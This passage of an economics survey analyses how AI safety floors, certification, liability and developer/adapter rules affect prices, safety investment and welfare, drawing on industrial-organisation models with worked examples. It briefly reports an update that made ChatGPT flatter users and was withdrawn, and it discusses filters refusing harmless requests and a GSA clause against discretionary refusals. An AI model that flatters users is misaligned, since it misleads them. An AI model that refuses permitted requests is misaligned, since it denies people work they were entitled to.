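A fixed level also removes the incentive to make a model seem safer than it is. Suppose customers believe the leader's model has a safety level of 0.253 when its level is 0.048, the same as its rival's. With no rule, the leader spends 0.032 creating this impression, customers pay 0.108 for a model worth at most 0.048 to them, and welfare is −0.010. A fixed level of 0.048 raises welfare to 0.017, even though only one developer remains. This works only if the regulator can measure real safety. If it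 can, publishing the measurements may correct customers' beliefs without banning safer models.

### Models that also differ in capability

The main objection to these calculations is that two equally safe AI models are rarely identical. One may write better code and the other better French. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* therefore treats performance and safety as separate investments.

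Suppose every customer needs a model. Half prefer developer A's and half prefer developer B's, and the extra amount that customers would pay for the model they prefer is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Both developers then charge 0.1. A developer that cut its price by 0.01 would attract another 5 percent of customers, worth about 0.005, but would lose 0.005 on the customers it already has. Each developer earns 0.05 before paying for safety, so both can stay in business at any mandated safety level up to about 0.32. The price is the same at all of these levels, so customers receive the whole benefit of added safety and developers bear the whole cost.

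So the objection holds wherever customers have strong preferences between models. The prediction that only one developer enters applies to tasks where customers see the models as interchangeable, perhaps sorting emails or answering routine questions about deliveries. Even where several developers survive, they can stand out mainly through capability because the safety level is fixed, which gives them a reason to move research money from safety to capability.

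Capability differences also weaken the case for floors. *Oligopolies with (Somewhat) Environmentally Conscious Consumers* (Deltas, Harrington and Khanna, 2013) studies products that differ in style and basic quality as well as in how green they are. A floor leads the greener firm to make its product less green, and welfare can fall. The leader in Ronnen's model responds in the opposite way. Differences in style already protect the greener firm from a price war, and when its rival improves, the greener firm loses customers and so earns less from further improvement. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* reaches a similar result, in which average quality may fall.

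### AI rules that resemble a fixed level

A rule comes close to fixing the safety level if it requires every developer to use the same filter, procedure or data format, or to wait the same length of time before each release. A rule can also set a minimum and forbid developers to exceed it.

A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, would prohibit AI systems from refusing government requests because of the seller's own discretionary policies (*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). In *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), Gibson Dunn interprets this as a limit on filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. On that reading, the law would set both the minimum and the maximum for those guardrails.

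Only parts of the draft set a fixed level. It does not require sellers to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could still differ between models. Its data protection rules are floors. Sellers must keep government data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends, but they may protect it further. The draft also puts the compatibility argument into practice by requiring open, standard data formats so that agencies can change supplier. An agency and a seller could agree to revise many of these terms for a particular order.

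*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on 1 October that GSA had issued a policy that incorporated some public comments. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the language would take effect on 19 October. The draft would have governed only work under federal contracts, so a developer could have kept stricter guardrails for its other customers, but it would have had to maintain two versions.

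## More sellers, limited capacity and safety that costs money per use

In Ronnen's two-seller market, a safety floor raises welfare because prices fall relative to the level of safety and more people buy. This result depends on how sellers compete, how many there are, what safety costs and how else their products differ.

### Sellers that commit to quantities

Suppose the two developers choose safety levels as before but then compete on quantity, with the same tastes and cost of safety. *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) gives the leader's share of potential customers as (2*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*) and the weaker seller's as *H*/(4*H* − *L*), where *H* is the leader's safety level and *L* is the weaker seller's. Each model's price equals its safety times its share.

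With no rule, the leader chooses almost the same safety as under price competition, but the weaker seller chooses 0.090 instead of 0.048. It can move closer to the leader's safety level because a rival that has committed to a volume does not respond with a price war. The floors of 0.06 and 0.09 used earlier would not bind here, so the table shows a floor of 0.12.

| | No rule | Floor of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
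| Leader's safety | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| Weaker seller's safety | 0.090 | 0.120 |
| Leader's price | 0.114 | 0.110 |
| Weaker seller's price | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Share of customers who buy | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Consumer surplus | 0.0402 | 0.0433 |
| Leader's profit | 0.0195 | 0.0154 |
| Weaker seller's profit | 0.0027 | 0.0025 |
| Welfare | 0.0624 | 0.0611 |

Buyers gain as a group, but the sellers lose more, as Valletti found. Total sales fall because a better rival makes it less profitable for the leader to serve many customers, and the weaker seller takes on only one customer for every two the leader gives up. Taking on more would lower the weaker seller's own price. The cheap model's price per unit of safety rises, so buyers with a taste for safety between about 0.27 and 0.31 are worse off, and some of them stop buying.

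Quantity competition also reverses the weaker seller's response to the leader. Pezzino calculates that if the leader adds one unit of safety, the weaker seller adds 0.05 under price competition but cuts 0.22 under quantity competition. When sellers compete on price, a safer leader widens the safety gap between them, which eases the pressure on prices. A safer leader under quantity competition serves more customers, so the weaker seller has fewer over whom to spread the cost of an improvement. A floor still prompts the leader to add a little safety, but under quantity competition this hurts the weaker seller instead of helping it.

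The weaker seller survives stricter floors than it does under price competition, with an exit threshold of about 0.187, roughly twice as high. When it leaves, welfare rises from 0.056 to 0.0625 because only one developer now pays for safety, though consumer surplus drops from 0.050 to 0.031. Pezzino concludes that monopoly would be best if the government could transfer money from sellers to buyers. The case for this is weak, since welfare is only about 0.0001 higher under a monopoly than with two unregulated sellers.

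Lower sales also reduce external harm. If each use harms outsiders by 0.1 × (1 − *s*), the floor of 0.12 cuts total harm by 0.0014, slightly more than the 0.0013 loss in welfare. Under price competition, a floor of 0.09 increased the same kind of harm. Lambertini and Tampieri likewise find that a binding floor is worthwhile if external harm is large enough. In their example, the best floor is 0.099, and it raises welfare net of harm by less than 1 percent. But they assume that harm depends only on total sales, so the floor reduces harm only by shrinking the market, which a cap on sales would do more directly.

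### Scarce computing capacity

AI resembles this case if developers must commit to computing capacity before they set prices and cannot quickly add more. Some evidence from late 2026 suggests this is true. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was struggling to get enough capacity from the large cloud companies. A November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by the analyst Patience, found that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62 percent of companies using Claude, 37 percent of those using ChatGPT and 32 percent of those using Gemini. However, developers may set plan allowances to sell more expensive plans rather than to ration computing capacity.

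The shortage may also be easing. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes startups with more servers than they can use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. A safety law may stay in force for years, so legislators should not assume that a shortage of a few months will keep softening price competition.

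If only the leader is short of capacity, neither model fits well. The leader cannot win over its rival's customers with a price cut, so the rival can improve its safety without provoking a price cut. The shortage works much like the cap on the established seller's sales that Boccard and Wauthy prefer to a floor, except that it comes from the chip market and ends when chips become plentiful.

### A third seller

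Scarpa's *Minimum Quality Standards with More Than Two Firms* (1998) adds a third seller to Ronnen's market. Pezzino reports Scarpa's results and solves the same market under quantity competition. The table converts Pezzino's figures to the units used here. Below the first row, each entry is the change per unit increase in the floor, starting from the level the lowest seller chooses on its own. An entry of +0.144 means raising the floor by 0.01 adds 0.00144.

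| | Price, two sellers | Price, three sellers | Quantity, two sellers | Quantity, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety with no rule | 0.253, 0.048 | 0.253, 0.050, 0.010 | 0.252, 0.090 | 0.252, 0.089, 0.026 |
| Leader's safety | +0.144 | −0.061 | +0.041 | +0.012 |
| Middle seller's safety | – | +0.226 | – | −0.010 |
| Average safety of models in use | +0.429 | −0.124 | +0.313 | +0.153 |
| Consumer surplus | +0.279 | +0.141 | +0.103 | +0.048 |
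| Leader's profit | −0.158 | −0.116 | −0.136 | −0.038 |
| Welfare | +0.121 | −0.007 | −0.033 | −0.028 |

Scarpa finds that under price competition, the middle seller adds safety. This moves it away from the improved model below it, but also brings it closer to the leader and requires it to spend more.

The leader, however, lowers its own safety level. In a market with two sellers, the leader gains from widening the safety gap partly because its rival can then charge more, which lets the leader charge more too. With a strong third model below it, the middle seller can't raise its price much however wide the gap above it becomes, so the leader has less reason to be exceptionally safe. In the extreme case where the two cheaper models are identical, their price is zero and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, as a monopolist would.

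The smallest seller leaves at a floor of about 0.019, and a floor just below that would lower the leader's safety by only about 0.2 percent. Average safety falls mainly because the cheaper models gain customers, most of whom previously had no model. Even if the leader kept its safety constant, the average would still fall by 0.09 per unit of floor.

Under quantity competition, more than half of the rise in average safety comes from people who stop buying the cheapest models. Average safety is a poor measure of a floor's success if it can rise because people lose access, though Pezzino treats the fall in average quality under price competition as a serious defect of floors. Under quantity competition, the middle seller also cuts its safety slightly because it loses some customers to the improved model below it.

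With three sellers, the floor lowers welfare in both markets, but under price competition the loss is a twentieth of what buyers gain. A regulator that gave buyers' gains slightly more weight than profits would still want the floor.

A floor's effect on welfare also changes sign for countries that import AI models, if their governments ignore foreign companies' profits. When only the leader is foreign, Pezzino finds that raising the floor by one unit increases domestic welfare by 0.108 under price competition and 0.011 under quantity competition. Domestic welfare falls only if the lowest seller is the only foreign firm. A government therefore has more reason to set a floor if the leading developer is based abroad.

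### Safety that costs money with every use

A per-use safety cost usually raises the price directly, unlike a fixed cost. Crampes and Hollander (1995), in *Duopoly and quality standards*, study two sellers whose cost per customer rises with quality, in a market where everybody buys. They find that a mild quality floor raises welfare and the lower-quality seller's profit. That seller's customers gain, but the higher-quality seller's customers gain only if the floor narrows the quality gap enough. If the higher-quality seller responds by improving its quality a lot, price competition intensifies less, and its customers also pay for the higher cost per customer.

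*Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion* (Ecchia and Lambertini, 1995) calculates the floor that maximises welfare in such a market. Suppose customers' taste for safety runs from 2 to 3 and serving one customer costs the square of the model's safety. Without a floor, the two sellers choose safety levels of 0.875 and 1.625 and split the market equally. The best floor is 1.20, and the safer seller responds by moving to 1.73.

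| | No rule | Floor of 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker seller's cost per customer | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| Weaker seller's price | 1.14 | 1.79 |
| Leader's cost per customer | 2.64 | 3.01 |
| Leader's price | 3.02 | 3.19 |
| Leader's share of customers | 50% | 36% |
| Weaker seller's profit | 0.188 | 0.222 |
| Leader's profit | 0.188 | 0.067 |
| Consumer surplus | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Welfare | 1.52 | 1.54 |

Both prices rise, but every buyer gains, including those who switch to the cheaper model, because the leader can pass on less than half of its extra cost and the weaker seller's margin also shrinks. Ecchia and Lambertini report that the leader's customers lose as a group if tastes for quality are high enough. This happens only because the group gets smaller.

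The assumption that everybody buys matters because it means higher prices cannot drive people away. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) drops this assumption and adds a benefit that does not depend on quality and is the same for every buyer. For an AI model, this benefit could be its ability to write a letter or fix a program.

Suppose this benefit is worth 0.8, tastes for safety run from 0 to 1, and each unit of safety costs 1 per customer. Nobody would buy a model with safety below 1. The formulas in the working-paper version, *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly* (Kuhn, 2000), imply that the weaker seller offers safety of exactly 1 at a price of 1.20 and serves 47 percent of potential customers. The leader offers safety of 1.75 at a price of 1.85 and serves 13 percent. The weaker seller earns seven times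 as much as the leader.

A safety floor of 1.1 raises the cheap model's price to 1.30. A buyer with a taste for safety of 0.6 values the extra safety at 0.06 but pays 0.10 more. The leader raises its safety to 1.925 and its price to 2.025, which leaves even the buyer who values safety most no better off. The share of people who buy falls from 60 to 55 percent, and both sellers' profits fall. Consumer surplus falls from 0.187 to 0.170, and welfare falls from 0.293 to 0.267.

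The result can also hold when some buyers value safety at more than it costs, though none do in this example. Kuhn proves that a small increase in the floor lowers welfare whenever the less safe seller earns more than the leader. If the highest possible safety is 3, this holds here until the keenest buyer's taste for safety exceeds about 1.46. Near that point, buyers gain from the floor, but sellers lose more than buyers gain.

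A regulator should find out which developer earns more and whether that developer's customers buy mainly on price. If most people choose AI models for their capability and price, and safety is expensive to supply with each query, Ronnen's result is a poor guide. Kuhn adds that badly informed buyers or harm to third parties could still justify a safety floor.

### What AI safeguards cost to run

The running cost of safeguards has fallen quickly, at least for developers that can look inside their own models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of filters required 23.7 percent more computation, and the next about 1 percent more. A developer with full data centres would have had to serve 19 percent fewer queries with the first version, but only 1 percent fewer with the second. The newer system screens all traffic with a probe that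 needs little computation because it reads signals the model already produces, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that needs more.

Other designs make users wait longer. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks an answer while an eight-billion-parameter model is writing it. This adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word), or a little over a second for a 500-token answer. *StepGuard* (2026) checks the actions of AI agents during multi-step tasks. Each check takes 0.6 seconds, and the checks take about 7 percent of the total task time. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, built a filter that reasons without writing its reasoning out. It was as accurate as a filter that writes its reasoning out, and 12.9 times as fast.

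When safety checks take 1 percent of computation, their per-use cost is too small to affect a large developer's prices much, so the economic model with a fixed safety cost fits better. An adapter that reaches the AI model only through the developer's servers can't read the model's internal signals, and may have to run a separate filter on each query. A safety floor for adapters is therefore more likely to raise prices than one for developers.

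### Products that differ in other ways

Customers may also prefer one model for its style or its skills. Garella's *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* models a market with both such preferences and differences in quality, where everybody buys and quality is a fixed cost. In one of its examples, the customers with the strongest preferences would pay 0.25 more for their favourite of two equally good products, and quality costs the weaker seller twice as much as it costs the leader.

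With no rule, the leader chooses safety of 0.556 and serves 83 percent of customers, while its rival chooses 0.056. A floor of 0.306 causes the leader to cut its safety to 0.356, and its share falls to 53 percent. The average safety of the models in use drops from 0.47 to 0.33. Customers who stay with the leader lose 0.05 each, and the rival's existing customers gain 0.10 each. Total consumer surplus falls slightly, and the sellers' combined profit falls by more than half.

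The leader cuts safety so much because the improved rival takes customers from it, and in this model the leader's best level of safety is always two thirds of its market share. The harm to buyers depends on how strong their other preferences are. If that strength were above one third instead of 0.25, the leader's price would fall by more than its safety, and its customers would gain too.

Garella also shows that a floor below every seller's existing quality can change the market if buyers are uncertain about quality. Suppose a new developer's model refuses 800 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but buyers think it is equally likely to refuse 800 or 400, so they expect 600. With a floor of 600, the worse possibility becomes 600 and buyers expect 700, although the developer has changed nothing. The developer then attracts more customers and invests more in safety, while the established leader invests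 less. If buyers are unsure about both sellers, such a floor can raise both sellers' quality, but Garella warns that this does not always happen.

### Price-fixing

A floor reduces profits from competition, which might tempt sellers to agree on prices instead. Ecchia and Lambertini ask whether such an agreement would last. They assume that each seller gets its competitive profit plus half the gain from the agreement, and that cheating ends the agreement permanently.

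In the model market described above, the weaker seller is more tempted to cheat on the agreement. With no rule, cheating earns it an extra 0.28 once and costs it 0.33 in every later period. With the floor of 1.20, cheating earns it an extra 0.38 once and costs it 0.34 in every later period. The one-time gain is larger because the floor makes the products more alike, so a smaller price cut wins the whole market. The weaker seller keeps to the agreement only if it values money in the next period at least 53 percent as much as money now, compared with 46 percent without the floor.

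So the floor makes price-fixing somewhat harder to sustain, as Ecchia and Lambertini conclude. Their formulas overstate the reward for cheating when buyers value quality highly, because the cheating seller's sales can exceed the number of customers in the market. The figures here cap those sales at the size of the market. If the floor ends a price-fixing agreement, consumer surplus rises from 0.46 to 1.25, far more than the floor adds in a market that was already competitive.

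Ecchia and Lambertini cite a contrary result by Häckner (1994), who found that agreements are easier to sustain when products are closer in quality. The effect of a floor on price-fixing therefore depends on the market. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, find that a floor can also hinder price-fixing when sellers compete on quantity, and that the resulting gain may outweigh the loss Valletti identified.

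The table shows the effects of a moderate safety floor that forces no seller out of the market. It leaves out harm to outsiders and treats safety as a fixed cost except where noted.

| Assumption | Safety of the best model | Buyers | Profits | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, price competition | Rises | All gain | Leader loses; weaker seller gains only from a very mild floor | Rises |
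| Two sellers, quantity competition | Rises slightly | Gain overall; some who care little about safety lose | Both lose | Falls |
| Three sellers, price competition | Falls slightly | Gain overall | All lose | Falls slightly |
| Three sellers, quantity competition | Rises slightly | Gain overall; some who care little about safety lose | All lose | Falls |
| Per-use cost, everybody buys | Rises | Weaker seller's customers gain; leader's may lose | Leader loses, weaker seller gains | Rises |
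| Per-use cost, less safe seller earns more | Rises or stays the same | Lose if they care little about safety | Both lose | Falls |
| Products also differ in style | Falls | Leader's customers may lose; others gain | Leader loses, weaker seller may gain | Rises or falls |
| Per-use cost, floor ends price-fixing | Rises | Gain most | Fall sharply | Rises |

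## Buyers who cannot tell how safe a model is

Most of the models so far assume that customers know how safe each product is. When they can't tell, the developer of a safer AI model may stop selling it. A floor can then also help by keeping safer AI models on the market.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made the basic argument with used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so average quality falls and the price falls with it. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, showed that this decline occurs generally in markets where buyers cannot judge quality, and asked whether a minimum standard could stop it.

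### When the safest sellers leave

Suppose five developers can each serve one corporate client. Their models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for safety, and serving a client costs them 40, 44, 48, 60 and 95 respectively. Clients know only the average score of the models on sale. The most eager client would pay 20 more than that average, and the others would pay 15, 10, 5 and 0 more. All developers charge the same price, the most that the least eager client served will pay.

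With all five models on sale, the average score and the price are both 60. The developer of the safest model has costs of 95, so it leaves. The average falls to 50 and the price to 55, which drives out the developer whose model scores 80. The price then falls to 50, but the other three developers can still cover their costs, so they stay.

| | No rule | Floor of 40 | Floor of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
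| Scores of models on sale | 20, 40, 60 | 40, 60, 80 | 60, 80 |
| Price | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| Consumer surplus | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Developers' profits | 18 | 58 | 62 |
| Welfare | 33 | 73 | 67 |

A floor of 40 bars the least safe model, which raises the average enough to bring back the model that scores 80, but not the safest one. If clients could see every score, the four safest models would all be worth supplying, and welfare would be 83. Leland also finds that a floor is usually not the ideal remedy.

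The developers as a group would choose the floor of 60, because with fewer sellers they gain more from the higher price than they lose from lower sales. Leland concludes that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. This is a reason for caution when leading AI developers help write a safety standard, even if they know the most about safety.

According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of Leland's model, floors help most when buyers care a lot about quality, when a higher price deters few of them, and when better quality costs little to supply. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that hidden quality alone doesn't justify a floor. Leland assumes that better sellers have higher costs. Metzger finds that if they have lower costs, the market doesn't necessarily supply too little quality, and a floor may do harm. This could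 apply to AI if the most skilled developers build safer models at lower cost.

### Reputation, and who loses the cheap models

Unlike Leland's sellers, whose quality is fixed, those in Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that became a 1983 article, choose their quality in every period. Customers judge them by the quality they supplied before, so a seller with a good reputation could secretly cut quality and profit from the lower costs until customers noticed. Sellers keep quality high only if the price of a good product exceeds its cost by enough to make the reputation worth keeping.

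The extra amount equals the savings from cutting quality to the legal minimum, multiplied by the interest rate and divided by the chance that customers notice a change in a given period. Suppose serving a customer for a month costs 10 with a safe model and 4 with the least safe legal one, and interest is 1 percent a month. The table shows the price the safe model must sell for, and how that price changes if a floor raises the cost of the least safe legal model to 7.

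| Chance that customers notice in a month | Price of safe model, no floor | Price of safe model, with floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.06 | 10.03 |
| 2% | 13.00 | 11.50 |
| 0.1% | 70.00 | 40.00 |

The floor lowers the price of the safe model because developers save less by cheating. It also helps a new developer that wants to build a reputation for safety. Until customers notice its quality, the newcomer must charge what the least safe model costs, and the floor cuts its monthly loss on each customer from 6 to 3. A floor makes entry harder in Ronnen's market, where customers see quality at once.

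A safety floor can hurt people who want a cheap model. Suppose customers have a 2 percent chance of noticing. With the floor, someone who used the cheapest model pays 7 instead of 4, and loses 1 if the added safety is worth only 2 to them. Someone who values the added safety at 3.50 gains 0.50. That customer didn't buy the better model before the floor because it cost 8.50, including the extra charge for reputation. Shapiro's 1983 article finds that the best floor generally excludes some products that some people would like to buy.

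No seller cheats in Shapiro's model. *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?* (Panzar and Savage, 2011) adds unexpected cost increases that lead some sellers to cheat. A higher floor can then raise or lower the price of good products, but it still limits how badly a cheating seller can treat its customers. An AI developer might be similarly tempted to skip safety checks that use computing power if computing power suddenly became expensive.

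### How many sellers remain

The number of developers that stay in the market under a safety floor can also depend on whether buyers can tell how safe a model is. *The Minimum Safety Standard, Consumers' Information, and Competition* (Marette, 2007) studies two firms that pay for care, which makes their products more likely to turn out safe. This assumption suits AI because training can leave unintended flaws in a model.

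Suppose two developers compete on price, and tests expose every dangerous model before sale. The keenest customer gains 1 from a safe model and loses 1 from a dangerous one, and building a model that is safe with probability p costs a developer 0.2p². Without a safety floor, each developer chooses a 38 percent chance of safety. The best floor requires a 56 percent chance, which raises welfare from 0.192 to 0.216, and both developers stay in business.

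Suppose customers can see neither how much care a developer takes nor how safe the resulting model is. With no rule, developers gain nothing from care, so customers expect dangerous models and don't buy. A floor can restore trade, but if two developers offer models that customers can't tell apart, the price falls to zero, so only a single developer can cover its costs. The best floor requires guaranteed safety and gives welfare of 0.175. If care cost over 25 percent more, no floor could restore trade, because a developer careful enough for customers to trust would lose money.

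A test that catches every dangerous model would raise welfare here by as much as 0.041, because it would let two developers compete under a lower floor. Marette therefore treats certification as a possible complement to a floor. Under quantity competition, two developers can stay in the market under a floor without such a test if safety is cheap enough.

### A floor as information

In Garella's example of a new developer, a floor reassured customers who underestimated the safety of the developer's model. Garella and Petrakis (2008), in *Minimum quality standards and consumers information*, find that a floor can lead all sellers to invest more when some customers see a product's true quality and others underestimate it. They suggest medicines and products containing chemicals as examples.

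The 2004 working-paper version, by Garella and Petrakis, gives formulas for two sellers. Suppose the first use of either model is worth 100 to a customer before counting safety, and the models are moderately close substitutes. Half of customers judge each model's safety correctly, and the rest assume it has none. Each developer then supplies safety of 10.9 at a price of 35.2. Both developers already meet a floor of 10, but once it is imposed, the customers who assumed no safety expect 10. Both developers then raise safety to 11.5 and prices to 36.9, and their profits grow by 10 percent. This could explain why developers support a floor that they already meet.

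The well-informed customers lose, because they pay 1.8 more for about 0.5 of added safety. Garella and Petrakis count the doubtful customers as winners, since they now expect a better product. But judged by the safety they actually get, these customers lose too, by about 1 percent of their surplus in this example. They correct their mistake and buy more, but the higher price outweighs that benefit. Welfare rises only because the developers gain. The floor has a larger effect on quality when there are more competitors.

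### Certificates and labels

With certification, buyers can see that a product exceeds some threshold, but uncertified products stay on sale. People who want a cheap model can still get one, and developers can still offer different levels of safety. Healthcare Economist reports that Leland also thought certification would probably be better than compulsory licensing.

Buehler and Schuett compare a quality floor with certification when two sellers pay for quality in advance and only some buyers can see it. Unlike a floor, certification can widen the quality gap between the sellers and raise their profits. If few buyers are informed, a certificate can attract many uninformed buyers, so sellers are willing to meet a demanding threshold. Certification then raises welfare more than a floor does, because it deters entry less.

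As more buyers become informed, fewer of them learn anything new from a certificate, so sellers have less reason to meet a demanding one. If all buyers can already see quality, a certificate adds nothing, but a mild floor can still raise welfare through price competition, as in Ronnen's market. Floors should therefore become more useful relative to certificates as buyers become better informed, provided both sellers can afford to comply.

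*Asymmetric Information, Quality, and Regulations* (Macedoni, 2021) models a market with many small sellers. In this model, raising the certification threshold drives out medium-quality firms and leaves products clustered near the bottom and near the certified level. A quality floor replaces cheap products with better but more expensive ones, which lowers welfare if costs rise too steeply with quality.

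A certificate is also useless to buyers who can't interpret it. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) focus on this problem in *AI as a Credence Good*, which models a market with two AI developers. A credence good is a product whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using it. In their model, some users understand evidence that an AI is reliable, while others respond only to price and speed. Users also prefer one developer over the other for other reasons, such as how well its AI works with their software.

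Suppose two developers compete for one unit of users, and the users with the strongest preferences would pay 1 more for their favourite developer. A reliable model is worth 2 more per user, but slower answers and higher running costs reduce that gain by 0.5. Building it costs each developer 0.3. If only a quarter of users understand the evidence about reliability, neither developer builds the reliable model, although welfare would be 0.9 higher if both did. About 65 percent of users must understand the evidence before one developer builds it, and about 80 percent before both do.

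A floor that bans the less reliable model makes both developers build the better one, and each still earns 0.2. But if reliability is worth only 1 per user, perhaps because people use the model to brainstorm, the same floor lowers welfare by 0.1. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour floors for uses such as medicine, legal compliance and safety-critical code, and they favour certificates where needs differ more.

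Liability can also give developers a reason to build reliable models, even if users understand nothing about reliability. In the example where a quarter of users understand the evidence, one developer would build the reliable model if a developer of the basic model had to pay 1 per user for harm that the reliable model would have avoided. But courts would have to trace the harm to the developer, which is difficult when a user may also have caused it.

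### What AI customers notice

AI fits the description of a credence good well. An invented legal citation looks like a real one, and a program may fail only in a rare situation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues, which found that people can see advice from algorithms as a credence good even after using it repeatedly.

Protection against misuse is even harder for customers to judge than reliability. Customers see a filter's drawbacks more clearly than its benefits, because they notice when it refuses a harmless request but not when it stops somebody else's attack.

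Direct evidence on whether customers pay more for safer AI models is scarce, and recent events point both ways. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Customers can evidently press a developer to fix a fault they see in ordinary use. But the GSA, also a customer, wanted fewer safeguards, and drafted a contract clause against discretionary refusals.

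Outside evaluations could help customers judge safety they can't observe themselves, but only if customers can compare the results. Developers' capability thresholds are already difficult to compare. European and US state disclosure rules for the largest developers may lead them to publish more without making it easier for a travel agency to choose a chatbot.

Even simple safety ratings can be hard to use. Marette cites crash tests of 12 small sport utility vehicles, which averaged 3.33 out of 4 in frontal crashes but 1.83 in side crashes. A vehicle's score in one test barely predicted its score in the other, yet people still bought all 12 models. A single overall label for an AI model would likewise hide differences between its protections against cyber and biological misuse.

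### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has popularised the idea that developers will compete to be safest. A leading developer that takes safety seriously can attract customers, and its rivals must improve their own safety to keep up. A developer can also show that a safety practice is affordable, which makes it harder for others to refuse to adopt it.

In 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework that commits it to stronger protections as its models become more dangerous. Other developers followed with their own frameworks, but Meta did so only 17 months after Anthropic. Competition may improve the practices of most developers while leaving a few far behind, and one careless developer can cause a disaster.

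Customers also reward reliability they notice in daily work much more than protection against rare disasters. In the example based on Shapiro's formula, a safe model that costs 10 to provide must sell for 70 if customers have only a 0.1 percent chance per month of noticing a cut in safety. Few would pay that, so reputation could not keep the model on the market. Even customers who knew the risk exactly would have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers.

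Competition is more likely to reduce invented citations, which customers can notice, than to prevent models from helping with a biological attack. A safety floor against such help doesn't depend on customers noticing the danger, but the regulator needs tests that can detect it before an attack happens.

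## Model developers and the firms that build on them

In the markets described so far, one firm decides how safe each product is, but many AI products combine the work of two firms. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by the researcher Benjamin Laufer, gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. A developer trains the underlying model and builds its general safeguards. An adapter, here a medical software company, then adjusts the model, tests it on clinical notes and monitors its errors. The developer cannot foresee every clinical use, and the adapter has difficulty finding flaws in a model it did not train.

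Legislators must decide whether the developer of an AI model or the firm that adapts it has to meet a safety floor. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari find that a floor on the adapter alone can make products less safe. In Tsoy's theoretical model, such a floor never makes products less safe.

### How a weak floor can backfire

In the simplest version of the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer first brings the AI model to a safety level *d*. The adapter then raises it to a final level *s*, and the product earns revenue in proportion to *s*. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and the adapter receives the rest:

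Developer's payoff = δ*rs* − *c*₀*d*²

Adapter's payoff = (1 − δ)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *d*)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm. If either firm declines to take part, both earn nothing.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. The adapter earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds, but each further unit costs more than the last, so it stops after adding 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer faces the same trade-off and also invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm's payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

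Now suppose the law requires the adapter's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it already reaches. The floor changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. Without the floor, the adapter would still add only 0.25, and the developer would earn 0.125. With the floor, the adapter must supply all 0.49 itself. That costs it 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, leaving a profit of 0.0049, which is still better than walking away. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, so it invests nothing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

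A developer that invests nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 if the floor is above 0.375. The adapter is willing to make the whole safety investment itself up to a floor of 0.5. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. A floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter just above 0.375. Above 0.5, the developer has to contribute to keep the adapter in business, and final safety rises with the floor.

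| Rule | Developer invests | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

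*Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) covered the study when the journal PNAS published it in July 2026, but the headline is broader than the result. In the study, a "weak" floor is one no higher than the safety level the firms would have reached anyway. Only some weak floors do harm, and a floor on the developer alone never does. The PNAS version describes its findings as showing what can happen in a simplified game, not as measurements of real regulation.

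In the table, a strict floor of 1 on adapters alone doubles safety, but the developer takes all the profit. The developer does best with an adapter floor of 1.125, which more than doubles its payoff to 0.42. A developer that wants governments to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models may therefore have a financial reason.

### How far the result extends

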